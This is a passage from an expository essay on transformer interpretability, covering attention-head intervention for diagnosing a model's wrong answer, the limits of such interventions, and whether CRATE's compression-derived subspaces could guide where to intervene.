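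Like the correlation between sparse rate reduction and generalisation, this prediction ranks models. Someone choosing between two designs might use it, especially the less obvious part about the length of training prompts, but it can't be used to identify which of a thousand prompts will make a given model fail. None of these studies tested whether an account helps people forecast a model's answers, the measure that Barez and colleagues recommend. Bai and Ma's scores come closest, but they measure how well another language model forecasts neurons' activity.

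### Diagnosing a particular failure

Suppose an engineer has to fix the "basketball" answer in a deployed model. On the gradient-descent account, the misleading sentences have outweighed what the model remembers, and the remedies are a deeper model or longer training prompts, both of which require retraining. The account doesn't identify the heads that carried "basketball" to the end of the prompt.

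Interventions can make models easier to explain and predict. If misleading sentences in a prompt stop a model from answering "tennis", an engineer could copy in the activity of one head at a time from a run without those sentences, and see which heads bring the answer back. Disabling those heads and asking ordinary questions would show what else they do. The same kind of copying revealed task vectors in language models, and *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* describes recent work in which researchers manipulated particular heads to control a model's behaviour.

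This approach also has gaps. Redundancy can hide a head's role, and according to the same review, researchers can remove most heads from some models without a catastrophic loss of performance. *From Concepts to Components* (2025) notes that earlier studies mostly tied heads to narrow behaviours, such as retrieving information or naming the next item in a series. It proposes a method for finding the heads behind an arbitrary concept. A successful intervention still describes only one model on one set of prompts, and gives little evidence of how a model with twice as many layers would behave.

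Most of the needs people describe are closer to diagnosing models than to designing them. Bai and Ma list editing a model's knowledge, pruning it, adapting it to new domains, steering it and debugging its errors, and they argue that a thorough safety audit would require understanding every neuron. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, says it is overridingly important to work out what models are thinking and how they operate, and adds that opacity makes it harder to judge whether AI systems are sentient. A coding rate or an energy doesn't directly meet any of these needs. The derivations have been more useful for designing architectures, where they have led to proposals for layers that have fewer parameters or need less computation.

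The compression account could still help with diagnosis if its subspaces are the right units for intervention. Researchers who copy or disable activity in a model have to decide which directions to treat as one component, and they have little theory to guide them. CRATE provides a candidate subspace for each attention head. An experimenter could copy the activity in one of these subspaces from a photograph of a wolf into the processing of a photograph of a husky, and compare the effect with that of a random subspace of the same size. If the learned subspaces changed the answer in more specific and predictable ways than random ones, the derivation would be useful for choosing where to intervene.
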